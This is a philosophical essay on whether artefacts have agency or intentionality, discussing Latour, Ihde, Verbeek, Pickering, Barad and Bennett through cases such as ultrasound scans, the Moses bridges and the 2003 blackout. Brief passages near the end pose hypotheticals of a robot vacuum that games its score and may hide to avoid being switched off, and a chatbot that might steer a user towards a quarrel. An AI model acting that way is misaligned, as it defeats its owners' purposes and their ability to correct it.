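*Morality and Technology* leaves much less room than the gun story for a man whose goal survives the detour unchanged. It criticises the division of labour in which engineers find the means and moralists judge the ends. Latour thinks this division fails because technology never offers a straight path to a goal. Beginners meet one obstacle after another, lose sight of the aim and return to it hesitantly. Experts no longer notice the detour because it has become a habit. By then the aim has shifted to fit what the tool makes possible, so in retrospect the tool seems to suit its purpose perfectly. Latour warns that "The detour will translate, will betray, your most imperious desires". He advises people who want to keep their intentions straight to avoid technology altogether.

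Suppose a woman buys a step-counting watch to get healthier. Six months later she is pacing the hallway at eleven at night, tired and with a sore knee, because the watch shows 9,400 steps and she wants 10,000. If a friend asks why, she may say she is looking after her health, and believe it. The watch's makers may not have wanted this either. This illustrates what Latour has in mind, since the end has changed along with the means and she hasn't noticed.

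However, Latour says this change of purpose happens every time, which is much harder to accept. A man who borrows a hammer to hang a picture usually hangs the picture and gives the hammer back. Latour would answer that a hammer opens up endless possibilities, so that anyone who grasps one becomes "literally another man", but having more options is different from having another purpose. Because he describes the change as unnoticed, he can also dismiss anyone who reports that their aim has stayed the same. A fair test would need a record of what people wanted before they picked up the tool, and he provides none.

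Latour's account nevertheless leads to a criticism of two opposite views, the instrumental view that technology is a neutral tool and the view that it is autonomous and follows a course nobody can master. He associates the second with Jacques Ellul and, in a different form, with Martin Heidegger. In *Pandora's Hope* he calls both views myths and says that they are symmetrical. Both assume that people and devices have fixed goals before they meet and that one side then imposes its goal on the other, and they disagree only about which side does so. Three years later he added that both themes hide a fear of finding out that there are no masters any more, "not even crazed technologies".

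This is a strong objection to either view as a claim about technology in general, but it does not rule out a particular machine whose goal stays fixed while its owner's changes. Latour lists the gun's takeover as a possible outcome, so he can't dismiss every case of it as a myth. Someone would have to examine a particular machine to find out whether it has happened there.

### The designer fallacy

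Latour is mostly concerned with what happens to users. Don Ihde, the founder of the theory of technological mediation, approached the question from the designer's side. Literary critics use the term "intentional fallacy" for the assumption that a text means whatever its author intended. In *The Designer Fallacy and Technological Imagination*, Ihde (2008) argues that histories of technology often make a parallel mistake. In these histories, a designer has an idea, shapes a passive material to fit it, and hands the result to people who use it as planned. He thinks this model leaves out unintended uses, the limits and possibilities of the material, and the culture in which people adopt the technology.

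The glue on Post-it notes is one of his cases. In 1968 Spencer Silver, a chemist at the American company 3M, was looking for a strong adhesive and produced one so weak that it peeled off again. Some years later his colleague Art Fry, who sang in a choir, realised that it could keep the bookmarks from falling out of his hymn book. The glue diverged from Silver's intention first in effect, because it was weak, and then in use, when Fry found a purpose for it. The material had a part in both divergences, since a stronger glue would have torn the pages, but the new purpose came from Fry.

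The comparison with literature has its limits, because we can call the glue a failure only by referring to what Silver intended, as with any malfunction. The Post-it case shows that another person's intention can replace Silver's as the standard, since a glue that peels off is a success for Fry's purpose.

Ihde calls the openness of artefacts to different uses "multistability". The idea comes from drawings such as the Necker cube, which we can see as if from above or from below. A hammer is for driving nails, but it can also hold down papers or serve as a murder weapon. Each use is stable, in that people can settle into it and the hammer will do the job. An artefact remains open to different uses even after any arguments about its design are over, but it cannot serve every purpose. Nobody can make a phone call with a hammer, for example.

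People sometimes fight over which uses of a technology will remain available. A park bench designed as a seat can also serve as a bed for someone who has nowhere else to sleep. If the city adds armrests in the middle, people can still sit on the bench but can no longer lie down on it. The city has then changed the bench to enforce the use its designer intended.

Designers' good intentions do not prevent a technology from serving other purposes. Albrechtslund (2007), in *Ethics and technology design*, examines value sensitive design, a method whose supporters try to build human values into technology from the start. A laboratory using this method designed an "augmented window", a screen that shows indoor workers a live view of the outside. It turned out that the screen could also be used for surveillance, because it shows the people outside. Albrechtslund objects that the method assumes too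 close a link between the context of design and the context of use. He says designers can anticipate uses but cannot predict them, because the relation between the two contexts is unpredictable in principle.

"Unpredictable in principle" is a stronger claim than the example supports. Nobody can foresee everything people will do with a live video of a public place, but it is easy to guess that somebody might watch the people in it. If multistability limits uses, as Ihde holds, then designers who know what their material can do also know something about what others might do with it.

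### The bridges on the way to Jones Beach

Ihde cites an essay with a famous case that appears to count against him, because the designer seems to have got exactly what he intended. Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) describes about two hundred low overpasses on Long Island, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Robert Moses, who controlled much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, was responsible for them. Winner claims that Moses wanted them low enough to keep buses off his parkways, which would make the beaches hard to reach for poor and Black New Yorkers, who often had no car. If Winner is right, Moses built his prejudice into the overpasses, and they had the effect he wanted for decades.

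Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999) traces it to two conversations reported there. Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's engineers, told Caro that Moses had instructed him to build the bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a planner, told Caro that he had once measured a parkway bridge with a yardstick, found eleven feet of clearance at the kerb, and concluded that Moses had made it low on purpose. Joerges found no earlier source for the claim that Moses intended to keep buses out.

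Joerges offers other explanations for the low bridges. American parkways generally excluded buses and lorries, so Moses had little reason to make room for them, and higher bridges would have cost much more. Long Island also had a dense network of ordinary roads and, since 1877, a railway. Joerges calls Moses a "structural racist", but he also quotes a 1951 report in which Moses complained that an 80-cent one-way fare was keeping low-income families away from the beaches and sending them to overcrowded Coney Island.

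Historians still disagree. History News Network's *Fact Check*, an excerpt from a *Washington Post* article, quotes an email in which Kenneth Jackson of Columbia University wrote that "Caro is wrong". Jackson cited the landscape architect in charge of the design, who had attributed the height to cost, and added that people could always get to Jones Beach by train and bus. Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell, also doubted the story until he took measurements. In 2017 he compared the twenty original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with twenty on other parkways of the period, and found that Moses's were substantially lower. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives his average for the eastbound side as 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, with four bridges below eight feet. Campanella concluded that Shapiro appeared to be right, although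 he accepted that the general ban on buses had nothing to do with race.

His measurements weaken the claim that Moses simply did what everybody else did. Cost could still have been the motive, since low bridges are cheaper. The ban on buses doesn't settle the question either, because a later government can repeal a ban far more easily than raise two hundred bridges. Moses had also blocked a railway branch line to Jones Beach, which fits Caro's account. The intention is therefore plausible, but the only direct evidence for it is one engineer's recollection decades later.

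The sociologists Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper thought that nobody would ever settle the matter and compared the story to an urban legend. In his reply, *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999), Joerges writes that Moses's intentions play no significant part in his own argument, because he doubts that Winner's claim holds for any artefact. In his view, the power of things lies in the rules and rights that govern their use, though people look for it in their shape.

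Even if Caro was right about everything, the bridges could not have excluded anyone on their own. They stopped buses, which kept out poor families only while those families had no car and no cheap train, so the bridges excluded fewer of them as more bought cars. The case therefore supports Ihde after all, because the designer's intention did not settle what the bridges would do. Joerges goes too far in the other direction when he says that shape matters only rarely and in trivial ways. No change in the rules would get a twelve-foot bus under a nine-foot bridge, and according to Caro, buses that occasionally tried to pass underneath had their roofs torn open.

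### Who holds the new goal?

In most of these cases it is easy to say who has the unplanned purpose. Fry wanted his bookmarks to stay in place, and the sleeper wants somewhere to lie down. Latour's gunman is a harder case because Latour attributes the new goal to man and gun together. By the end of his chapter he has generalized this, writing that purposeful action and intentionality are properties of institutions, not of objects or humans. He points out that an abandoned gun is only a piece of matter, and that an abandoned gunner is still human but no longer a soldier.

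Some purposes require institutions. Nobody can intend to win an election in a country that has none, and a passenger who wants to fly to São Paulo depends on pilots, airports and air traffic controllers. But a purpose can depend on something without belonging to it, as with the robot that needs a sofa to hide under. Suppose the angry man would never have wanted to kill if he had not picked up the gun. The gun then helps explain why he wants to kill, but he waits until his victim is alone and prepares an alibi because of his own aim and beliefs. If he sells the gun to a farmer who shoots rabbits, his wish to kill does not pass to the farmer.

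Defenders of Latour may object that this argument looks for a single owner of a goal, when his point is that goals don't have one. They could cite armies and companies, which plausibly have aims that no individual member holds. But an army has orders, committees and chains of command, through which it can adopt an aim, notice that a plan is failing and choose another. A man and a gun have no such arrangement. The man does all the noticing and choosing, so the pair has no aims beyond his.

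Brey (2005) describes a "realist" position that artefacts act and that their agency does not reduce to that of the people who make, regulate or use them. Realists compare this with buying a sandwich, which is still your action even though society shapes it in many ways. The first half of the position is reasonable if "agency" means making a difference, because the effects of a low bridge are not just the sum of what various people decided. But the comparison suggests a stronger kind of agency. You buy the sandwich because you are hungry, and you would try another shop if this one were closed, whereas a bridge has no motive and cannot look for another way to satisfy one.

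For many practical purposes, it doesn't matter whether guns and bridges have goals. A legislator who believes that guns make quarrels deadlier has a reason to restrict them either way, and a city that wants buses on a parkway has a reason to rebuild the bridges. But it does matter when we ask whether a machine's aims can differ from its maker's. Glue, concrete and triggers were poor candidates for having goals, because they cannot change what they do in order to keep reaching the same result. The examples Latour and Ihde chose therefore leave open whether a device that can do this might have a goal that nobody gave it.

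## Can an artefact be directed at something without having a mind?

Verbeek doesn't credit artefacts with minds, but he argues that even ones as simple as glue and triggers, which cannot pursue goals, can have a kind of intentionality. For him, it is enough that they give direction to what people perceive and do.

### From directing to intending

Verbeek (2008), in *Morality in Design*, presents this as an argument about what "intentionality" means. It has roughly five steps:

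1. When people use an artefact, it directs what they do and how they perceive the world.
2. The Latin verb *intendere* can mean simply "to direct", and in that sense a thing can intend something without being conscious.
3. The intentions of designers and users do not fully account for an artefact's directing role.
4. Artefacts therefore have a material form of intentionality, which they do not merely borrow from people.
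5. They have it only in their dealings with people, so strictly speaking it belongs to the combination of person and artefact.

The first step of the argument, that artefacts can direct people, is hard to dispute. Dutch supermarkets fit their trolleys with a coin lock so that shoppers will bring them back, and some trolleys have wheels that jam when anyone pushes them out of a permitted area. Other artefacts direct perception. Someone who feels only tired may start to feel ill after reading 38.5°C on a thermometer.

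The claim about designers and users is meant to rule out derived intentionality, such as that of the sign on the fire door. Verbeek supports it with cases in which technologies had effects that nobody had planned. People used the first cars, which reached only 15 kilometres an hour, for sport and to treat lung disease, because they thought that driving at that speed surrounded the patient with healthy "thin air". Unplanned effects can also arise when people use a technology exactly as its designers meant. Young people with mobile phones make fewer fixed appointments because they can ring each other at any time, but the phone's designers had not set out to change how teenagers meet.

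Energy-saving light bulbs were designed to reduce electricity use. Verbeek, drawing on Dutch research from the 1990s, reports that people put them in places they had previously left dark, such as gardens and the fronts of their houses, and that electricity consumption rose. The householders presumably wanted light outside, and nobody wanted consumption to rise. The bulbs' effect clearly diverged from the designers' purpose, without anyone intending it.

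It is less clear that the bulb was directed at anything. It made an hour of light cheaper, so people bought more hours, which economists call a rebound effect. A cut in the price of electricity might have lit up the same gardens, and we wouldn't say that the new price intended it. Verbeek's cases show that no designer or user intended certain results, but it may be that nothing else intended them either, just as nothing intends the pattern of puddles on a badly laid pavement.

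### Adding the device's directedness to the user's

Instruments that detect what people cannot are a better case for Verbeek. A radio telescope picks up radiation that is invisible to the eye and translates it into an image astronomers can interpret. Verbeek (2008), in *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality*, points out that there is no original perception for the image to copy.

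This helps to explain what he means by "composite intentionality", in which a device's own directedness is added to the user's. The telescope is directed at the radiation and the astronomer is directed at the image, which lets her observe a galaxy in a way the human eye can't. The telescope's sensitivity to radio waves can't come from her, since she can't sense them herself.

But sensitivity is very common. A puddle is sensitive to temperature, in that it freezes when the air gets cold enough. One difference is that a telescope can be wrong, while a puddle can't. If a mobile phone in the car park swamps the receiver, the astronomers will call the signal false. However, it is false only because they built the telescope to study the sky. Someone who wanted to catch people using phones in the car park would call the same signal correct. So although the telescope itself is sensitive, people set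 the standard for what it ought to detect.

### The fetus on the screen

Verbeek develops his position most fully through the ultrasound scans that Dutch couples were offered during pregnancy. At the first, between the tenth and twelfth weeks, the practitioner worked out the age of the fetus and measured the thickness of the fold at the back of its neck, which is usually combined with a blood test to estimate the risk of Down's syndrome. At the second, in the twentieth week, the practitioner examined the whole body for defects, from heart conditions to a harelip.

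The scanner's picture, made from echoes of sound waves, is not a neutral view of the womb. It shows the fetus without the mother's body around it and enlarges it so much that it can look the size of a newborn. Parents may learn the sex, start using a name and put a print in the baby album. All this encourages them to see the fetus as a separate person.

The scan also makes the fetus a possible patient. Practitioners measure it and compare the results with medical norms, so pregnancy becomes a process for professionals to monitor. A condition that parents would once have discovered at birth is now something they might have prevented, at least where abortion is available.

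The parents, in turn, become decision-makers. If the neck measurement suggests a high risk of Down's syndrome, only amniocentesis, in which a doctor draws off some of the fluid around the fetus, can show whether the child has it. Verbeek put the chance that the test would cause a miscarriage at about one in 250, and wrote that this was often higher than the chance that the child had Down's syndrome. Couples can refuse every scan, but that is also a decision. He suggests that even those who only want to know the due date will find it hard not to study the practitioner's face for a sign of bad news.

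These influences can work in opposite directions. Seeing the fetus can strengthen the parents' attachment to it, and opponents of abortion use ultrasound images in their campaigns. But Verbeek cites a 2006 Dutch newspaper report to support his claim that the twenty-week scan appeared to increase abortions for less severe defects, such as a cleft lip. Fathers often feel more involved, and find it easier to get time off work for a scan than for a visit to the midwife. Mothers lose some of their special knowledge of the pregnancy to the professionals, who may begin to treat the womb as an environment that needs monitoring.

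Verbeek (2014), in *Some Misunderstandings About the Moral Significance of Technology*, says that ultrasound was not developed for medical diagnosis, let alone to change abortion practice, and that nobody explicitly wanted parents to face a decision about abortion. He is probably right about the engineers, but his earlier paper explains that the second scan took place in the twentieth week partly because Dutch law allowed abortion, under certain conditions, until the twenty-fourth. Whoever chose that week presumably meant parents to have time to decide. Part of what Verbeek credits to the technology therefore came from a plan for using it.

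The picture's effect on how parents see the fetus is a more convincing example of something unplanned. But it is the parents who come to think of the fetus as a patient. The scanner helps cause that thought without having any thoughts about the fetus.

### The path and the Matterhorn

Peterson and Spahn (2010), in *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, object that influence of this kind is not intentionality. Verbeek, using an example from Ihde, had concluded that fountain pens and word processors each have an intentionality because each promotes a particular way of writing. A fountain pen slows the writer down, giving them time to think a sentence over, while a word processor makes it easy to go back and change individual words. Peterson and Spahn answer that a man-made path through an Alpine valley also promotes a particular use but performs no intentional actions. They write that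 saying otherwise would be "a deeply misleading use of philosophical terminology".

Their example helps show where the meaning shifts. Verbeek gives "to direct one's course" and "to direct one's mind" among the meanings of *intendere*, and both phrases describe someone who directs herself. A walker trying to reach a mountain hut directs her own course, and she will turn back if she finds she has taken the wrong fork. The path directs the walker, but it isn't trying to reach the hut, and it isn't directed at the hut in the philosopher's sense of being about it. The walker can look forward to a night in the hut even if, unknown to her, it burned down last winter, whereas the path can only lead to where the hut stood.

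In *Confronting the Moral Dimensions of Technology Through Mediation Theory*, a symposium on Verbeek's 2011 book *Moralizing Technology*, Peterson challenged Verbeek's claim that binoculars, thermometers and air conditioners have a share in intentionality because they help to shape new experiences. He rewrote Verbeek's passage with mountains in place of the technologies and argued that it applied just as well to the Matterhorn. Anthonie Meijers had suggested to him that artefacts differ from mountains because people make them intentionally. Peterson agreed, but pointed out that Verbeek's definition makes no use of this difference.

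Verbeek replied that Peterson wrongly assumes that only human intentions can make a technology morally significant, and he offered ultrasound as a counterexample. This misses the objection, because Peterson had discussed the human intentions behind artefacts as a possible way for Verbeek to tell a thermometer from a mountain, and Verbeek did not offer another in his reply.

Verbeek also said that his critics had misread him. He wrote that his claim is "simply" that technologies help to shape moral intentions by mediating how people are directed at the world. This is much weaker than his 2008 statement that artefacts "can have intentions" in the literal Latin sense. It is also easier to believe, and Peterson and Spahn had already accepted that technologies have important and often unforeseeable effects on people. But if technological intentionality means only this, then only the user is directed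 at anything, and the artefact changes how the user is directed.

Verbeek would say that this way of putting it assumes the separation between people and things that he wants to give up. In his ultrasound paper he wrote that humans and technologies no longer have a separate existence. Peterson and Spahn think this confuses where people's ideas come from with what exists. Many people's moral opinions depend partly on what the Pope says, whether they agree with him or react against him, but they and the Pope still exist separately. This comparison is a little unfair to Verbeek, whose point is that people become particular kinds of subject through the technologies they live with, as couples became deciders through the scan. But a scanner can make a couple deciders without becoming part of whoever decides.

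### Who is free when a couple has a scan?

Verbeek's interest in intentionality comes from a larger question about moral agency, which philosophers usually think requires both intentionality and freedom. He holds that moral agency arises in combinations of people and artefacts, and that neither has it alone. Like Latour, he uses the example of a shooting, where he attributes agency to the gun and the person together. This alarmed audiences, and Verbeek recalls that while he was working on his book, someone asked him at least once a month whether he really thought we should blame cars for traffic accidents. He does not, and insists that people remain responsible for what they do with technology.

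Verbeek recognises that artefacts cannot be free, because freedom requires a mind. But he thinks that if freedom meant the absence of outside influence, people would not be free either. Drivers who complain that a speed limiter takes away their freedom forget that wide roads, gentle bends and powerful engines were already influencing how fast they drove. He therefore describes freedom as a relation to whatever influences us. He takes the idea from Michel Foucault's late work on the sexual ethics of ancient Greece and Rome, where the aim was to give desire a deliberate form rather than suppress it or be ruled by it.

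Expectant parents can do something similar with ultrasound. They can have the scan only to learn the due date, or ask for a risk estimate to prepare for a child with health problems but refuse amniocentesis. They can also have every test or none. On Verbeek's account, they are free if they see how the technology affects their situation and take a position on it, even though they can't return to a time when there was nothing to decide.

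This is an attractive account of freedom. Ibo van de Poel, who criticises much else in Verbeek's book in the symposium, thinks it shows convincingly that people can be moral agents in a world full of technology. It gives much less support to the claim that artefacts share in moral agency, because the scanner can't take a position on the couple as they can on it. Verbeek answers that freedom is located in the association between them. Van de Poel objects that what is true of a whole need not be true of its parts. He can think, but it doesn't follow that his leg can. So even if a couple and a scanner together formed a moral agent, that would not give the scanner any agency.

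The anthropologist F. A. Hanson defends a bolder version of the view in *Which Came First, the Doer or the Deed?*, arguing that everything necessary for a deed shares responsibility for it, including moral responsibility. He adds that a combination of things can be morally responsible only if it includes a rational human being, which is why nobody holds an overflowing toilet morally responsible for water damage. That condition undermines most of his argument. If a rational human can be responsible without any particular tool, but no combination can be responsible without a rational human, then responsibility seems to depend on the human.

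Arzroomchilar and Novotný observe that many philosophers in this dispute agree that artefacts have moral significance but disagree about how to understand it. Brey (2014) concludes that artefacts have important moral roles but are not moral agents, and the ultrasound case does not require a stronger conclusion.

### Changing what people can do

Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers tried to explain the influence of artefacts without attributing agency to them. Their paper *Artefacts Without Agency* (2009) introduced the "action scheme". Peterson and Spahn report that this is the set of actions open to someone in a given situation, each with its own degree of attractiveness. An artefact can add an action to the set or make an existing one more or less attractive. Mobile phones, for example, added new ways to keep in touch.

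The idea fits most of Verbeek's cases well. The energy-saving bulb made lighting the garden cheaper and so more attractive. Ultrasound added several options, including testing for Down's syndrome and refusing the test. It also removed an option, because parents can no longer simply wait for the birth without having chosen to. Nobody has to intend these changes, and neither the bulb nor the scanner has to be directed at anything to cause them.

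Action schemes describe perception less well. Two couples might have the same options, but if only one has seen the fetus on a screen, only that couple may think of it as a baby with a name. Illies and Meijers could correctly say that the picture has made abortion less attractive to that couple, but this would not explain why. Verbeek's description is more informative on that point. He says that Illies and Meijers treat technology as the context in which people make moral decisions, whereas he thinks it is involved in the decisions themselves.

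Illies and Meijers also objected that Verbeek's view would have us blame a murderer together with his pistol, although we send only the murderer to prison. Verbeek replied that recognising a pistol's influence on what someone does is no reason to blame the pistol. That is fair, but it makes the combination of man and pistol an agent that nobody can hold to account as a whole. The combination includes the pistol's influence, at the bottom of the ladder of agency, and a responsible human being, at the top. Verbeek has not shown that combining them adds another agent.

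Peterson and Spahn also object that action schemes don't single out technology, since a storm or a new volcanic island changes the options of someone sailing from Syracuse to Athens too. This would matter if Illies and Meijers wanted to show that artefacts have a special moral status. But it is an advantage for explaining how a mindless thing can redirect people's lives, because storms do this without having intentions.

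Peterson and Spahn hold that artefacts are neutral tools, in a weak sense of "neutral". They imagine a terrorist who presses a button on a suitcase. If the suitcase contains an atomic bomb, he does something terribly wrong, but if it is empty, the same movement may do no harm. The bomb affects how we should judge the action, but it is neither an agent nor responsible. The example is persuasive, although "neutral" is an odd word for an object that can determine whether pressing a button kills many people. Verbeek's critics stretch the word to emphasise that artefacts don't have minds, much as Verbeek stretches "intentionality" to emphasise how much artefacts matter.

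### Mirrors, implants and language models

Verbeek thinks that some newer technologies go beyond mediation. One is the "persuasive mirror", a screen with a camera that shows people how they will look if they keep up their present habits. He says that such a device induces intentions in its users, and even that it uses people to do its work. But the mirror is a weaker case for technological intentionality than the ultrasound scanner. The mirror's designers wanted people to live more healthily, so if someone looks into it and gives up smoking, it has served its designers' purpose.

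His most troubling example is a Dutch patient with Parkinson's disease. Stimulation from an electrode in his brain greatly reduced his symptoms but also made him uninhibited. He had affairs and spent too much money, and he did not really notice the change in himself until the stimulator was switched off, which left him bedridden again. While it was off, he chose to enter a psychiatric hospital, where he could have the stimulator on and be protected from himself.

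Verbeek calls the man's intentions under stimulation the product of a hybrid, half human and half technology. We can't easily say how far they were the man's own, but that is an uncertainty about him and not about the electrode, which had no desire for affairs or shopping. Alcohol can also make people do things they otherwise wouldn't, and we don't attribute half of the resulting intentions to the alcohol. The case better illustrates what Verbeek says about freedom, because the man could not escape both the disease and the effects of the treatment at once, but he could decide how to live with them.

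Mediation theory also applies to language models. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to help her write to her brother about their late mother's house. The draft is full of shares, deadlines and legal rights, and it presents her brother as an opponent, much as the scan presents a fetus as a patient. As she reads it, she begins to think of him that way, though she didn't want to and the developers may not have wanted it either.

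By Verbeek's original standard, that is enough for the chatbot to have a share in intentionality, and the direction it gives her differs from what its developers meant. But a printed book of model letters could have had the same effect. The chatbot would have influenced her in the same way whether or not it was aiming at anything, so we can't tell from its influence whether it was. We would learn more from what it wrote after she told it that she wanted to make peace. If it dropped the deadlines, the first draft was probably just a standard letter. If it kept finding new ways to set her against her brother, whatever she asked for, we would have some reason to suspect that it was pursuing a quarrel.

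## What do posthumanist accounts say about machine agency?

Verbeek wrote that humans and technologies no longer have a separate existence. Many posthumanists would object to the words "no longer", because they think humans were never agents separate from technology. Bennett takes an example from the philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who thinks early humans first learned to reflect when stone tools reminded their makers of past needs and suggested future ones. If he is right, tools helped produce the minds that people usually credit with inventing them.

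The posthumanist philosopher Rosi Braidotti argues that a self takes shape through its relations with other people, animals and machines. Andrew Pickering, Karen Barad, Jane Bennett and N. Katherine Hayles each describe what agency would be if that is so, and they disagree about whether it includes having goals.

### Pickering and the bubble chamber

Pickering (1993), in *The Mangle of Practice*, uses "material agency" to mean the things instruments and substances do that no human does for them. His main case is the bubble chamber, a detector that became the principal tool of experimental particle physics in the 1960s and 1970s.

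In the early 1950s, physicists were trying to study strange particles, which they had discovered with cloud chambers. A cloud chamber is a tank of vapour in which droplets form along the path of a passing particle, so that a camera can record its track. Strange particles rarely appeared in these chambers. Donald Glaser, at the University of Michigan, reasoned that a denser filling would put more matter in the particles' way and so produce more of the events he wanted. He tried various liquids and solids, but none showed a track. In 1952 he succeeded with a superheated liquid held under pressure. When he released the pressure, the liquid began to boil, and bubbles formed along the tracks.

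Pickering calls each failure a "resistance", meaning an obstacle to a goal, and each change of approach an "accommodation". He calls the back-and-forth between them the "mangle", after the old device for squeezing water out of laundry.

Glaser next tried to use his chamber on cosmic rays, which arrive at irregular times. He connected it to an electronic detector that would set it off whenever a particle passed through, but no tracks appeared. He tried a series of other triggers, including the faint plink that the liquid made as it began to boil. Eventually he concluded that the tracks vanished before the chamber had time to expand. He gave up on cosmic rays and took the chamber to particle accelerators, where particles arrive on schedule.

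Glaser had not wanted to do this. Part of his aim had been to save cosmic-ray physics, so that he could work "in a nice peaceful environment" away from the big machines. To keep his project small even at an accelerator, he built a chamber filled with xenon, which is so dense that a fairly small chamber could produce interesting results. The xenon chamber showed no tracks either, until colleagues at Los Alamos suggested adding ethylene. By then Glaser, who had started with one graduate student and $2,000, had a team of nine and was spending about $25,000 each on salaries and equipment. In 1960 he joined a still larger team at Berkeley, and soon afterwards left physics for molecular biology.

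The chamber's behaviour changed what Glaser was trying to do, much as Latour says that devices change their users' goals. But Pickering does not give the chamber a goal of its own. While he accepts ANT's view that things act, he deliberately breaks its rule of describing people and things in the same terms. He writes that people imagine states of affairs that do not yet exist and try to bring them about, and he sees no reason to think that televisions or DNA molecules do the same.

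The historians Simon Schaffer and Steven Shapin told Pickering that agency and intentionality belong together, so he should not speak of material agency at all. Pickering answered that philosophers had written about agency in nature without attributing intentions to it. He also cited William Whewell, who in 1841 listed men, horses, water and wind as "agencies" that might do a piece of work. This is a reasonable defence of the word, provided that nobody later treats agency as evidence of a purpose.

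Pickering also points out that a resistance is an obstacle only because somebody wants something. Tracks that fade quickly are a problem only for someone trying to photograph them. Every resistance in his story is therefore a divergence in effect that depends on Glaser's goal. Material agency can also surprise people pleasantly. Glaser had found that the inside of a chamber must be extremely clean, and others came to accept this as a rule. A. J. Schwemin, a technician at Berkeley, ignored it and built a large "dirty" chamber with joints between metal and glass, and it worked well.

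Pickering goes further and says that the pattern of resistances "just happened". This is a fair description of how things stood for Glaser at the time, since he couldn't have known which arrangement would work. But Glaser later explained that the chamber expanded too slowly, and this was as true of the first trigger as of the last. Pickering refuses to read such explanations back into the story because he wants to describe research as it unfolds, but we need them to judge whether the chamber was pursuing something. Glaser's explanation accounts for the failed triggers without attributing a goal to the chamber.

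Pickering bases his claim that only people have goals on observations about things like televisions. The claim is harder to apply to a navigation program, which compares several journeys that nobody has made yet and selects one. The program may not want to arrive anywhere, but it does represent a future state, so Pickering would need to say what else a goal requires.

### Barad and the line between maker and machine

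In *Posthumanist Performativity*, Barad (2003) objects that Pickering still treats agency as a property of individual things, human or nonhuman. Barad calls the alternative "agential realism" and develops it at length in *Meeting the Universe Halfway* (2007).

Karen Barad's account starts from the work of the physicist Niels Bohr. Bohr argued that measuring a particle's position requires an apparatus with fixed parts, such as a ruler nailed to a table, while measuring its momentum requires movable parts, so the same apparatus cannot do both at once. Barad reads Bohr as saying that "position" has no definite meaning apart from an arrangement that could measure it, which is a stronger claim than the common reading that we cannot know both quantities at once.

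When light passes through two slits, for example, it forms a pattern characteristic of waves. If experimenters change the apparatus to reveal which slit each particle of light went through, the pattern disappears. For Bohr, each result describes light together with a particular apparatus, so the two do not contradict each other, as they would seem to if both described light by itself.

Barad calls light and apparatus together a "phenomenon", and holds that phenomena are more basic than the things we distinguish within them. Barad replaces "interaction" with "intra-action" because "interaction" implies two things that existed before they met. An "agential cut" is the separation of observer from observed that a particular arrangement produces. Such cuts can fall in different places, but Barad holds that once a cut exists, there are objective facts about what is on each side.

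On this view, neither people nor machines possess agency. Suchman's *Agencies in Technology Design* takes as its motto Barad's statement that agency is "not an attribute but the ongoing reconfigurings of the world". This view also holds that there is no ready-made boundary between a machine and its maker.

The robot vacuum cleaner that hides when its bin is full illustrates this last claim. If its engineers count the score that it learned to increase as part of the robot, they will say that the robot is pursuing something they didn't want. If they count the score as part of their own instructions, they will say that they asked for the wrong thing and got it. They can't settle which description to use by examining the wiring, and their choice may affect who has to pay for the repair.

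But on either description, the robot leaves the room when its owner comes looking, and the engineers still have to find out whether it does so to avoid being switched off. Barad's account leaves room for that question, since the robot is on one side of a cut and there are facts about it. But the account doesn't help answer the question, because Barad doesn't say what would make something on one side of a cut have a goal.

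Barad extends Bohr's argument well beyond the laboratory and denies that this is an argument by analogy. But physicists disagree about Bohr's interpretation even for electrons, and an argument about measuring electrons does not show that a vacuum cleaner and its designers have no separate existence. Barad could reply that people become the designers of this robot only by making it. That is true, but those people existed and wanted clean floors before they made it.

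### Bennett and the blackout of 2003

Bennett, a political theorist, agrees with Barad that isolated individuals do not have agency, but she attributes it to groups of people and things. She borrows the term "assemblage" from the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari for a collection of unlike parts that work together without any one part controlling the rest. Her best-known example is the North American electricity grid, which she describes as a mix of coal, wires, computer programs, profit motives, legislation and much else.

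On 14 August 2003, the power grid collapsed across a large part of the United States and Canada. In Bennett's account, several generators in Ohio and Michigan disconnected for unrelated reasons, which changed the flow of power through the transmission lines. A brush fire damaged one line, and others came into contact with trees. As each line failed, the remaining ones carried more power until they too overloaded and disconnected. Safety devices then cut off one power station after another to protect them from damage by the grid, and each disconnection put more strain on the rest. In one minute, twenty generators along Lake Erie disconnected. Bennett reports that the blackout affected 50 million people over about 24,000 square kilometres and shut down more than a hundred power plants, including 22 nuclear reactors.

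This is a clear case of divergence in effect. The safety devices protected their own power stations, as their designers intended, and in doing so helped cut off electricity to millions of homes.

Bennett also explains why the grid had become fragile. In alternating current, voltage and current rise and fall in waves. When the waves are in step, they deliver the "active" power that runs a lamp. Refrigerators and air conditioners also need "reactive" power, in which the waves are out of step. Reactive power keeps up the voltage of the whole system but dissipates over long distances, so it is best to generate it near the people who use it. American legislation in 1992 allowed companies to buy electricity in one part of the country and sell it in another. The busier lines then needed more reactive power, but a plant that produced it had less electricity to sell. Legislators who wanted a national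 market had not foreseen the shortage of reactive power.

An engineer or an economist could accept the story so far, but Bennett adds that electricity "sometimes chooses its path on the spot". Her evidence is that when the lines south of Lake Erie disconnected, the power that had been flowing along them reversed direction and ran in a huge loop from Pennsylvania through New York and Ontario into Michigan. This surprised the operators, but it was not a choice. Current divides among the available lines in proportions that depend on their electrical properties, so someone with a good enough model of the grid could have calculated where it would go.

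Bennett says that assemblages have a "trajectory", a direction of movement that need not lead towards any particular end, and she distinguishes this from having a purpose. A landslide, for example, has a trajectory but no purpose. She does not think that electricity has plans, but she follows the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza in speaking of a "striving" in all bodies, which makes it easy to forget the distinction.

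She defends this language by arguing that human agency is itself mysterious. If we don't know how people manage to act, she asks, how can we be sure that nonhuman things make their mark in a different way? The question loses force because we understand quite well why the current went to Michigan, and the explanation doesn't involve anything like an intention. Our ignorance about how people act gives us no reason to add one.

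Her account of responsibility has more practical consequences. She thinks human intentions are real but affect outcomes less than we suppose. She compares someone acting within an assemblage to a cyclist on a gravel road, who can lean to either side but doesn't control everything the bicycle does. She concludes that individuals cannot bear full responsibility for their effects, and that we should be slow to single out one culprit. She admits that the directors of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company whose plant was among the first to fail, were "all too eager" to agree. A company spokesman had asked investigators to consider the large, unplanned movements of power.

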